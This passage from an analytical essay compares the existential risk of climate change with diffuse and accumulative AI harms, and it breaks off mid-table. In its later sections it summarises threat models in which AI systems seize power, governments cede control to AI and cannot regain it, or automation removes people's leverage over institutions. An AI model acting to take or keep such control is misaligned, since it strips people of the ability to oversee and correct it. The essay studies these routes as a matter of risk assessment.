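That is a good argument about temperature, but it does not fully answer Ord. Scientists could predict the temperature correctly and still overlook something that the heat would do. Before the 1980s, they knew how powerful nuclear weapons were but had not thought of nuclear winter. But researchers have long looked for such an effect in climate change without finding one, which is a reason to put the chance below Ord's figure. How far below is a matter of judgement. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours page put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the present version's estimate.

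Other researchers think the worst cases have been studied too little for anyone to be confident. Kemp and colleagues argued this in "Climate Endgame" (2022), and Beard and Kemp returned to it in *Existential Change* (2024). They cite a text analysis which found that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or above less often than its likelihood would justify. The imbalance seems to have got worse in later reports.

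Beard and Kemp offer several explanations. The 2015 Paris Agreement drew attention to its targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and hotter worlds are harder to model. Climate scientists also had reason to be cautious after years of attacks from the fossil fuel industry, and some people fear that talking about the worst cases will make the public give up. The IPCC works by consensus, which tends to leave out the more extreme possibilities.

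If Beard and Kemp are right, the risk is more uncertain than the lowest estimates imply, though not necessarily high. They give no probability of their own. Ord and his critics both want much more research on extreme warming.

Forecasts of economic damage are uncertain too. Halstead prefers models in which 4°C of warming does as much harm as losing about 5% of global income, although he accepts that they leave out tipping points and war. Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has warned that climate shocks could halve global economic growth between 2070 and 2090. A University of Exeter report, *Recalibrating Climate Risk* (2026), also argues that economic models understate the danger. If these warnings are right, climate change will make people much poorer than Halstead expects, but even a severe loss of income is far less severe than a permanent collapse.

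The writer Mark Lynas is far more pessimistic, and has put the chance of civilisation collapsing at 30–40% if the world warms by 3°C. Critics say he misread a study of American crops and wrongly concluded that farming in the United States would fail completely. Even if his estimate is right, a collapse would be existential only if people could never recover from it.

### Indirect risk

Climate change could also contribute to a catastrophe that something else causes. Ord calls anything that increases other existential risks a risk factor, and he measures it by how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. He guesses that removing the threat of great-power war would lower the total by about 1 in 60. For climate change he suggests between 0.1% and 1%, so it may matter more as a risk factor than as a direct risk.

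These are the main estimates so far:

| Who | What they estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change itself, next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction from direct effects, all future time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction from direct effects | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ord | Addition to other existential risks, next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
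| Halstead | Existential catastrophe from indirect effects | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Addition to other extinction risks | About 1 in 10,000 |

The indirect estimates are especially rough. Halstead struggles to get his above 1 in 1,000, which is the bottom of Ord's range. 80,000 Hours guesses that the indirect risk is at most a few orders of magnitude higher than its direct estimate. But there is no obvious reason to link the two, because something that could never kill everyone by itself might still make a nuclear war much more likely.

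War is the route that worries people most. Failed harvests, rising seas and heat could displace large numbers of people and destabilize governments. One suggestion is that water shortages might worsen the conflict over Kashmir between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Halstead replies that poverty and weak governments have so far been much bigger causes of civil war than climate, and that researchers have hardly studied climate's effect on wars between states. He finds it hard to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China.

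Ord also doubts many stories in which two disasters strike together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Ord puts the risk of an existential natural pandemic at 1 in 10,000. Even if extreme climate change had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would make such a pandemic ten times as likely, it would add only about 1 in 22,000 to that risk.

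Ord takes the everyday strain of climate change more seriously. Governments have limited time, money and goodwill, and what they devote to climate change is unavailable for other dangers. If this made the risk from unaligned AI a tenth higher, total existential risk would rise by about one percentage point, ten times Ord's figure for climate change itself. He stresses that these numbers are only a sketch, and says that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger danger than he does.

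Beard and Kemp think we should ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk in a particular kind of world, and that it is a mistake to ask whether it is an existential risk at all. A rise of 3°C might be manageable if countries cooperated and people trusted their institutions, but catastrophic in a world of hostile, unequal states that were mass-producing autonomous weapons. Whether the Earth would stay habitable is an easier question, and Beard and Kemp warn against treating the answer as an estimate of the whole risk.

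They also worry about how people might respond. Governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but if a nuclear war then stopped the spraying for a long time, temperatures could rise sharply. Leaders might also use an emergency to take powers that nobody could check. A permanent regime of this kind would be an unrecoverable dystopia, an outcome that studies of heat and harvests do not cover.

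### Which version of the premise to use

The most defensible version of the climate premise is that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone through heat, hunger or rising seas. Ord, Halstead, Thorstad and 80,000 Hours all accept this. Beard and Kemp object that it leaves too much out, but they don't call it false. However, it is too narrow to support the inference from climate change to AI, because extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe.

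A sceptic can reasonably use a broader version of the premise, that climate change by itself has about a 1 in 1,000 chance or less of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. This version covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, although there is little evidence about dystopia. The 1 in 1,000 figure is Ord's, the highest of the direct estimates in the table, and he made it before the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity.

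The sceptic should not claim that climate change adds almost nothing to existential risk. Estimates of the indirect risk run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and nobody has strong evidence for any of them. Using them would also make the climate inference partly circular, because much of the indirect risk that Ord describes is risk from AI and engineered pandemics that climate change makes somewhat worse. An estimate of the full risk from climate change therefore depends on an estimate of the risk from AI, and cannot be independent evidence that AI is safe.

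This restriction matters most for accumulative risk, whose closest parallel in climate change is strain that could leave the world less able to avoid a war or survive a pandemic. That risk is indirect, so we can learn little about it from the low estimates for direct extinction.

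## Find what makes climate change survivable

At least six conditions keep climate change from becoming existential. Warming has an upper limit, and because the damage is uneven, some regions would stay habitable. A damaged economy emits less. People can cut emissions and adapt to the warming that still happens. Firms and governments need living, working people, so they have a reason to protect them. If civilisation collapsed, survivors might rebuild it.

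Some of these conditions would hold even if nobody did anything. Others depend on human agency, meaning people's collective ability to notice a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. The second kind can only protect people from harms that leave that ability intact.

### Limits that need no decision

Warming has a physical ceiling because fossil fuel is limited and a runaway greenhouse effect appears to be impossible. On Halstead's figures, burning all the recoverable fuel would most likely cause about 7°C of warming. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that nature also helps stabilise the climate by absorbing more carbon dioxide as more of it builds up. These limits would hold even if every government ignored the problem. But 7°C is a lot of warming, so the ceiling alone does not explain why people would survive.

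They would survive partly because warming does not harm every place equally. Ord compared a very hot Earth to a newly discovered planet that was mostly ocean, with only a third of our land. Nobody would conclude that civilisation was impossible there. The comparison is fair about the amount of land, but it leaves out the transition. People who had always lived with so little land would not have to move billions of refugees across borders or fight over what was left.

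Disasters already do very uneven damage. The World Meteorological Organization, in *Economic costs of weather-related disasters soars but early warnings save lives* (2023), counted just over two million deaths from weather, climate and water disasters between 1970 and 2021, more than 90% of them in developing countries. In developed economies, more than 80% of the disasters with recorded losses cost less than 0.1% of GDP, and none cost more than 3.5%. In small island states, some cost more than a year's GDP.

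Wealth explains much of this difference, since rich countries can afford sea walls and good forecasts. People created that part of the unevenness. But a high plateau stays cooler than a desert without anyone having to act, and that natural unevenness is what makes extinction unlikely.

Damage to the economy also reduces the emissions that cause warming. If heat and failed harvests made the world much poorer, people would travel, build and manufacture less, and emissions would fall even if no government tried to cut them. This is a negative feedback, a response that weakens the process that set it off. Similarly, global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5% in 2020, when governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of Covid-19, then rebounded when businesses reopened.

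The feedback is slow, however, and it does not undo past warming. *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, a 2026 article in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, reports that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming. If an economic collapse cut emissions in half, the world would still warm by about 0.1°C every ten years. If the collapse ended emissions completely, the temperature would stay high for centuries.

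Bringing warming back down to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years' worth of emissions. Nobody knows whether even a rich world could do this, and a ruined world could hardly attempt it.

The feedback also depends on the economy needing people. Heat and hunger reduce emissions because they harm the workers and customers who keep factories running.

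### Cutting emissions

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an Emissions Gap Report every year, which estimates how much the world will warm by 2100. The estimates have fallen a good deal since countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015:

| If countries ... | 2015 | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their current policies | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
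| Carry out their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | – | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

The 2015 figures come from *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*, by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which notes that UNEP has changed its methods since 2015. Despite these changes, UNEP concludes that projected warming has fallen significantly.

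Clean energy is one reason climate change is survivable. Since 2015, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP's scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast, according to the Mail & Guardian. Emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by 0.8% a year after 2016, as Carbon Brief reports in *UNEP* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024, and the data are too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked.

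An estimate of risk can also fall because people learn that the risk was lower all along. Ord gives climate sensitivity as an example and distinguishes it from emissions, where people lowered the risk by acting.

UNEP's warming projections fell by about 0.3°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, for both reasons. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes two thirds of the drop to new pledges and updated policy projections, and the rest to changes in method. So people achieved, or at least promised, about 0.2°C of the improvement, and the rest was a correction.

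The longer trend is harder to break down by cause. The world is no longer on the worst of the emissions pathways that scientists used to model. But Ord calls those pathways somewhat arbitrary, and the worst one may never have been very likely, so the distance from it is a poor measure of what people achieved.

Studies that compare emissions with what they would have been without a policy are better evidence. UNEP's 2026 report draws on more than 220 policy evaluations. Policies for the electricity sector cut emissions by 9% on average, while carbon taxes and emissions trading cut them by 5–13%. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the fall in projected warming might suggest. Cheap solar panels probably explain some of the difference, although government support helped make them cheap.

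People can also reverse their progress. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, which UNEP expected to cancel about 0.1°C of the progress. The estimate based on pledges got worse that year, which one of the 2026 report's authors blamed on the American withdrawal and higher estimates of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Governments can't undo a discovery about climate sensitivity, though later research might revise it.

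The discovery concerns only the atmosphere, so it is no guide to other kinds of harm. Any wider lesson from climate change has to come from the part of the risk that people reduced by acting, and that reduction is a reason for optimism only where people can still act.

Each projection also leaves up to a one-in-three chance of more warming than the stated amount. Warming of 2.8°C would be far from the extremes, but much of the existential risk comes from hotter outcomes.

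### Adapting to the rest

Adaptation means changing society to reduce the harm from whatever warming still happens. It is sometimes unplanned. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pedestrian road deaths, which fell partly because people became more careful. But speed limits and safety campaigns also helped, and adaptation usually benefits from such deliberate efforts.

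The best evidence that people can adapt to a more dangerous climate is the decline in deaths from weather disasters. National Geographic reports that these deaths fell from over 50,000 a year in the 1970s to fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s. The world's population grew by roughly 80% over the same period, so the risk to each person fell even further. Early records are also less complete, so the true decline may be steeper.

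WMO gives much of the credit to early warnings and better disaster management. Storms and floods have killed more than half a million people in Bangladesh since 1970, and single cyclones there used to kill tens or even hundreds of thousands. Warnings now give people time to leave. The UN's disaster agency, UNDRR, says that death rates are six times lower in countries with comprehensive warning systems. The systems don't explain the whole difference, because the countries that have them also tend to be better governed.

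More recent figures are less clear. Thomet (2026), in *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up*, counts 305,156 deaths from weather disasters between 2015 and 2025, compared with 354,428 in the previous decade. Storm deaths fell from 184,237 to 36,652, mostly because the earlier decade included Cyclone Nargis, which killed 138,366 people in 2008. Without Nargis, storm deaths would have fallen only from about 46,000 to 37,000.

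Recorded deaths from all the other hazards rose from about 170,000 to 269,000, partly because researchers now have better data on heatwaves, especially in Europe. But disaster databases still miss most deaths from heat. The Lancet Countdown, which monitors the effects of climate change on health, estimates that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, 63% more than in the 1990s. Population growth explains some of the increase. Heat still kills many times more people than storms and floods do, so the falling death toll covers only the smaller part of the problem.

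People are also getting better at surviving disasters, though not at avoiding them. Deaths from disasters fell from 2.11 per 100,000 people in 2005–2014 to 0.75 in 2015–2024, while the number of people affected rose from 1,199 to 2,445 per 100,000, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). These figures cover earthquakes as well as weather.

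Adaptation has limits. Marina Romanello, who directs the Lancet Countdown, told Thomet that better infrastructure has saved many lives but can do less when disasters follow one another with no time to recover. Some losses are permanent. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, it would not grow back just because temperatures fell again.

All this evidence also comes from a world that has warmed by about 1.4°C at most. A country that can evacuate a coast before a cyclone may not be able to feed itself after 5°C of warming. We can conclude from the record that people save lives by responding to climate damage, but not how much warming they could cope with.

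### Why firms and states protect people

Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that let most of its population die would lose its income and its army, so even leaders who care nothing about their citizens have a reason to keep them alive. People who are needed can also bargain for more than survival by striking, refusing to pay taxes or taking their skills elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this dependence on people.

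Protecting people from the weather can also pay for itself many times over: the WMO estimates that early warning systems return at least ten times what they cost. Yet in 2023 only half of countries had one, and coverage was especially poor in the least developed countries and small island states. A high return is not enough to get a system built if the people who would benefit cannot pay for it and those who could pay do not depend on those people. Rich countries have a strong incentive to protect their own people but a much weaker one to pay for protection abroad.

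A need for human labour also protects people better against extinction than against dystopia, because it is a reason to keep them alive rather than to treat them well. Slave owners' need for labour gave them no reason to free the people they enslaved.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

The first reason to think humanity could recover from a collapse is that many people might survive it, about two billion even on the estimate by Richards and colleagues. The survivors would also have plenty of time to rebuild. Even if it took them 2,000 years, the loss would be terrible but not permanent.

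They also would not have to start from the beginning. They would know about modern technology and have crops and animals that took their ancestors thousands of years to breed, and they could take refined metal from abandoned cities instead of mining it. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, which suggests it did not depend on one stroke of luck.

Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the 14th century. This is some evidence that civilization could recover from a climate catastrophe. But the plague left fields, buildings and tools undamaged and did not change the climate, so a worldwide collapse after extreme warming would be much harder to recover from.

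The epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas may have killed as much as 90% of the local population. Many communities survived, but Europeans conquered most of the land, so the survivors could not rebuild their societies on their own terms. To recover, a society needs control over land and resources as well as enough people and knowledge.

There must also be some population below which recovery is impossible. Ten people could never rebuild the modern economy, as Ord accepts, but a billion probably could. Nobody knows where the threshold lies between those numbers, and it may depend on whether the survivors live close enough together to trade and specialise.

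Survivors of a collapse caused by climate change would face two problems specific to that cause. They would have little fossil fuel left with which to industrialise again, and they would have to farm in a hot climate for centuries, whereas a pandemic or a nuclear winter would eventually end. Neither problem seems likely to prevent recovery for good if hundreds of millions of people survive in several regions. But no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, so there is no direct evidence for this judgement.

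### Which conditions depend on human agency

If people lost the power to respond while the climate went on warming, there would still be a physical limit to the warming, and some regions would still be habitable. These two conditions are the main reasons for ruling out extinction.

Human agency matters more for forms of existential catastrophe other than extinction. Without it, small groups might survive in cooler regions for thousands of years but never rebuild, which would be an unrecoverable collapse. And if people permanently lost the power to shape their future, a limit on how hot the planet gets would not restore that power.

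Two conditions are harder to classify. A shrinking economy would emit less without anyone deciding to cut emissions, but harm to people would still have to shrink the economy. Firms and states might protect people who had no political power, but only if they still needed those people's work.

| Limiting condition | How it limits the harm | Would it fail if people lost the power to respond? |
|---|---|---|
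| The hazard has a physical ceiling | Keeps the planet from becoming too hot for any human life | No |
| Harm is uneven | Leaves some regions habitable | No, though fewer people might reach them |
| Damage weakens its cause | Slows further warming, but does not reverse it | No, as long as the economy still depends on people |
| People can cut emissions and adapt | Reduces both the warming and the deaths it causes | Yes |
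| Firms and states need people | Gives them a reason to keep people alive | Only if they no longer needed people's work |
| Survivors could rebuild | Keeps a collapse from being permanent | Yes |

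## Test AI harms that leave people in charge

Some diffuse AI harms closely resemble climate change, because people keep running governments and companies while the damage builds up. These harms include disinformation, loss of trust in institutions, new ways for criminals to break into computer systems, closer government surveillance, and economic disruption from automation.

In these cases people also stay in charge, at least at first, so most of the conditions that make climate change survivable should still apply. If climate change's low existential risk is evidence that any diffuse AI harms are survivable, it should be evidence that these are.

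### From small harms to collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes how such harms could end in an existential catastrophe:

1. Many AI systems cause small disruptions in different parts of society.
2. The disruptions spread and make one another worse, and institutions become less able to correct what goes wrong.
3. A shock that a healthier society could have absorbed sets off one failure after another.
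4. Civilisation collapses and never recovers.

The second step matters most. She borrows it from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a whole affect each other, and applies it to the economy, politics and the military. For example, a government uses AI to increase surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further. Society may partly recover from some of these disruptions, but it becomes more fragile overall, so by the third step even a modest shock could be enough.

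Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, called the "perfect storm". In it, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through internet-connected fridges and mirrors, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and financial systems.

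Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash and people riot. Faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh does not present this as a forecast or give it a probability. The early steps are easy to imagine, since blackouts, market crashes and riots have all happened. The last step is much less developed. She says recovery would be extremely difficult and irreversible collapse would be a real possibility, but she does not explain what would stop survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries.

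The scenario also includes a lot of automation, so it is not purely about harms that leave people in charge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes further and treats accumulative risk as a gradual loss of control. In its model, AI takes over people's jobs until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This is closer to gradual disempowerment and needs a separate test, because it removes people's economic power as well as straining society.

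### What the climate comparison supports

Kasirzadeh likens the build-up of AI risk to "other global existential threats such as climate change or nuclear weapon proliferation". Each emission of greenhouse gas or new nuclear weapon adds only a little to the danger. She concludes that an existential risk can result from many smaller events.

But the comparison supports an existential risk from AI only if climate change is itself an existential threat, and it very probably is not. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change and from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 each, so anyone who used Kasirzadeh's two examples to estimate the risk from AI would start from about 1 in 1,000 as well.

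The word "irreversible" can be misleading here, because a change in the climate can be irreversible without causing an irreversible collapse of civilisation. If an ice sheet melts, it may not grow back for thousands of years, but people can move inland and carry on. The same could be true of AI harms. For instance, people might never again be able to trust a video as evidence, but they could still find other ways to check what happened.

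The undercutting version of the climate inference succeeds for AI harms that leave people in charge. Climate change shows that ordinary choices can add up to serious harm, but it is a poor example of such harm becoming existential.

### Interaction and lost resilience

Kasirzadeh's best reply is that the low climate estimates mostly cover the direct effects of heat, hunger and rising seas, whereas she is worried about several weakened systems failing together. Harms that are survivable on their own could still be disastrous in combination.

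Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make the same complaint about their own field in *Climate Endgame*, pointing out that few studies examine how climate damage could set off larger crises. For example, a cyclone might destroy a region's electricity supply just before a deadly heatwave. They also describe "latent risk", which stays dormant until conditions change. A society might manage climate damage in normal times, but the same damage might stop it from recovering after a nuclear war.

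Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, expect the worst effects of climate change to come from conflict, famine and mass displacement. Citing Kasirzadeh, they think AI could also destabilise societies and economies. To explain why connections between countries can be dangerous, they borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade helps a country through a bad harvest but can also spread a large failure around the world.

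Kasirzadeh uses this kind of connection to answer the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She argues that those collapses did not spread worldwide, whereas Covid-19 quickly disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. This is a good reason not to rely too much on history, because a global collapse might leave no unaffected neighbours to help. But it only explains how a collapse could become global, not why it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from Covid-19.

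The reply also means that the sceptic cannot use low estimates of direct climate effects to show that interacting AI harms are safe. Since Kasirzadeh cannot use climate change to show that interacting harms become existential, her case has to rest on evidence about AI.

### The polycrisis argument

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines how AI could cause one. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, divides the argument into three claims:

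1. AI will cause several different kinds of harm.
2. These harms will interact, so the total will be much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales begins by assuming a world where people remain in charge. Many governments and companies share power, change is slow enough for people to keep up, and no AI system has goals so unlimited that it tries to take over the world. AI still becomes much more capable and spreads throughout the economy.

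The argument for the second claim is that some harms would make society worse at dealing with all the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in Britain, where health services had little spare capacity at the worst times. Rich people could pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they would have less reason to fix public problems. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what was wrong.

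If Bales is right, AI could damage people's ability to respond even if it replaces no one. Climate change can do this too, but AI might do it more directly, because it can affect the information people use to understand their problems.

However, Bales aims only to show that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies ways a space mission might fail. Bales does not claim that one is more likely than not. The paper therefore concentrates on what could go wrong and mostly sets aside the benefits of AI, though its footnotes acknowledge that interactions can also reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI carefully, and AI might make governments more capable. A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the existential risk is very low.

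The third claim is the most speculative, and Bales defends it by dropping the assumption that people stay in charge. The paper gives three main routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. A few people or countries could use AI to gain extreme power and keep it. Competition could push companies and governments to hand most important decisions to AI systems, until no human was in control. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society already in disarray.

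In all three, most people lose control of their future. The polycrisis makes that loss more likely, but the loss itself could make the damage permanent. Bales briefly mentions two routes to permanent damage that do not require losing control. A weakened society could be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war, or someone could use new weapons developed with AI. In the first, AI harms would be a risk factor, like the strain that climate change puts on governments.

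### Precedents in finance and social media

Financial crises may be a better model than climate change for how a society loses resilience. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this comparison in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a commentary that draws on Kasirzadeh's work. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so individual problems did not lead to stricter rules. The system seemed sturdy until reserves were so low that a shock could bring down many banks at once.

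Vredenburgh concludes that people should not count on a small AI accident to warn them in time, because a system can absorb small shocks until it is close to failure. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use to test how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Nobody has yet developed a good equivalent for society's vulnerability to AI, whereas scientists can track climate change by measuring the temperature every year. But the financial crisis was not existential either, and central banks learned from it.

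Social media is a precedent for harm that builds up through everyday use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that people who assess AI safety tend to overlook this kind of harm because they focus on vivid disasters and individual bad outputs. They call this "trajectory neglect". Each post in a feed may be acceptable even though the feed as a whole shows someone only a narrow range of opinions. In one study they cite, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later.

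Li and colleagues think chatbots could strengthen this kind of feedback. A social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection and may remember earlier conversations. If someone keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted, each reply might be sympathetic and reasonable, but over several weeks, together they could make it harder for that person to consider other explanations for the disagreement.

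The evidence so far is limited. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. In a four-week experiment, researchers assigned people different types of chatbot conversation and found that the type had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

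Li and colleagues treat accumulative risks as a separate problem that deserves attention alongside existential ones. They do not claim that repeated use of AI is generally harmful, or that the harm would be as severe as an existential catastrophe. Their paper therefore supports the early part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, that harm can build up without a single alarming event, but not the claim that it ends in collapse.

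The sceptic can also point out that billions of people have used social media for years without civilisation collapsing, whatever harm it has done. This is only mildly reassuring, because social media is still young and AI can do much more.

### The six conditions in the perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a useful test because it includes so many harms at once. The six limiting conditions from climate change would not all survive it equally well:

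| Limiting condition | Does it hold in the perfect storm? |
|---|---|
| The hazard has a physical ceiling | Partly. Blackouts and market crashes cannot make the planet uninhabitable, but engineered pathogens might have no comparable limit. |
| Harm is uneven | Mostly. The cyberattack hits three continents, and people who rely least on digital systems would lose least. |
| Damage weakens its cause | Yes, once the power fails, because AI systems need electricity. |
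| People can reduce the harm and adapt | Much less than before, because they no longer trust each other or cooperate. |
| Firms and states need people | Less than before, because automation has replaced many workers. |
| Survivors could rebuild | Probably, unless war or disease kills nearly everyone. |

The third condition may work better for AI than for climate change. Carbon dioxide keeps heating the planet long after the factory that emitted it has closed, but a data centre without power cannot produce propaganda or attack a bank. However, the blackout comes late, and it would not remove existing distrust or undo the release of a pathogen. Almost nothing in the scenario slows the damage before the blackout, and Jedlička (2026) criticises this omission in *Why do we need social singularity?*.

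People's ability to respond is the condition that weakens most. Part of this weakening starts years before the cyberattack. Vredenburgh points out that each new use of AI may bring clear benefits and add very little risk, so a cautious government that judged them one at a time could approve them all. Governments also struggle to cooperate once the crisis begins, but they still exist, and people can still disconnect a faulty system or repair a power station. A weakened ability to respond could lead to a great many deaths, but it would have to stay weak for generations to make the collapse permanent.

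The blackout might even make firms and states need people more, since employers would want workers again if automated warehouses and offices stopped working. But those workers might not know how to do the jobs. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that as technology becomes more complex, people often lose the equipment and knowledge needed to return to older methods. Most people also depend on industrial farming for food, so a long breakdown could cause mass starvation.

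Survivors would still have some advantages over the survivors of extreme warming. A cyberattack does not heat the planet for centuries, and causing one does not use up most of the world's fossil fuel. Their prospects would depend heavily on how destructive the wars were. Rebuilding is a reasonable expectation, but Arnscheidt and colleagues consider it unclear whether humanity could recover from a global collapse.

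### What would make the collapse permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent. For existential outcomes that follow a catastrophe, the calculation is

existential risk = P × (1 − Q)

P is the chance that AI leads to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that, if this happens, humanity still avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control.

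As an invented example, suppose that P is 20% and Q is 99%. The existential risk is then 0.2%. If harms interact so strongly that P doubles to 40%, the risk doubles to 0.4%. If P stays at 20% but Q falls to 90%, the risk rises tenfold, to 2%. Kasirzadeh's argument is mostly about P, because it explains how small harms could cause a global breakdown. To show that the risk is high, she would also need good reasons to think that Q is well below 100%.

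Such reasons are harder to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that disruption does not necessarily lead to collapse, nor collapse to extinction. People live in many places and do not all depend on the same infrastructure. Even a century without recovery would not by itself show that society could never recover.

A second disaster could prevent recovery. In the perfect storm, small laboratories can already make dangerous pathogens and countries are already at war, so an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might follow the blackouts. The AI harms would then have made an existential catastrophe more likely, but much of the danger would come from the weapons. Without a second disaster, something else would have to block rebuilding for thousands of years, and nothing in the scenario obviously would. Lost skills and broken power grids are serious problems, but people have developed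 both from scratch before.

The other possibility is that the crisis permanently changes who makes decisions. A small group might use surveillance systems and autonomous weapons that governments already had to take over during the crisis. Or frightened governments might ask AI systems to restore order and later find that they could not take back control. People could then regain electricity, food and peace without being able to choose their own future. The harm would no longer leave people in charge, so their past recoveries from plagues and financial crises would be much weaker evidence that they could recover from it.

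## Test AI that displaces human agency

People could lose control of their future during decades of peace and growth as well as in a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, in which companies, governments and audiences keep replacing people with AI systems because the systems do some job better or more cheaply.

The inference from climate change is weakest here, because several of the conditions that limit climate change's harm depend on people's ability to respond, and people would be losing that ability.

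### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is explicit control, which people use when they vote or choose what to buy. The other, which the researchers call implicit alignment, comes from institutions' need for human labour and thought. The same need gives firms and states a reason to protect people from climate change.

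Explicit control, such as voting, partly depends on this need for human cooperation. A president who ignored an election result would need soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some might refuse. If machines did those jobs, the result would still be legally binding, but fewer people could enforce it.

Institutions have still often treated people terribly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this harm had a limit, because a society that failed its people badly enough collapsed. This negative feedback, like a ruined economy emitting less carbon dioxide, works even if nobody understands the problem.

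Governments' dependence on their people has never protected those people well, since the Soviet and Chinese governments survived famines that killed millions. But an automated government might outlast its whole population, which no government could do before.

### What changes when AI can do the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers could move to tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could replace human thinking in general, which might leave workers with no other tasks to move to. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on what AI alignment and law have in common, notes that competition could force even companies that would rather keep their staff to replace them in order to keep up with more automated rivals.

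People would also lose influence as consumers. Companies make what their customers can pay for. If wages shrank to a small share of income, companies would have less reason to grow food and build houses, and more reason to build power stations and data centres for one another.

Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously. Beliefs and customs pass from person to person, so one that killed or ruined everybody who adopted it would not spread far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes responding to the paper, accepts this and agrees that the constraint would no longer apply once AI made human labour obsolete. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and kept many of them company, an idea could spread widely without benefiting any human.

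Governments would need fewer people too. AI systems could process tax returns, draft laws, watch the public and eventually fight. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, and some rulers have lost power as a result. A ruler with automated weapons would not face that risk.

The argument about governments seems stronger than the one about culture. Rulers and citizens often want different things, so it matters a lot whether rulers need citizens. It is harder to say what a culture that didn't need people would be like, or how quickly it would become harmful.

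### What workers are worth to a government

Taxes give a government another reason to care about its citizens. Suppose a country has a yearly output of 100 units and the government takes 30% of it, whoever earns it. Then something halves what workers produce, perhaps an epidemic, a general strike or years of bad schooling. The cost to the government depends on how much of the output workers were earning:

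| | Workers earn 60 | Workers earn 5 |
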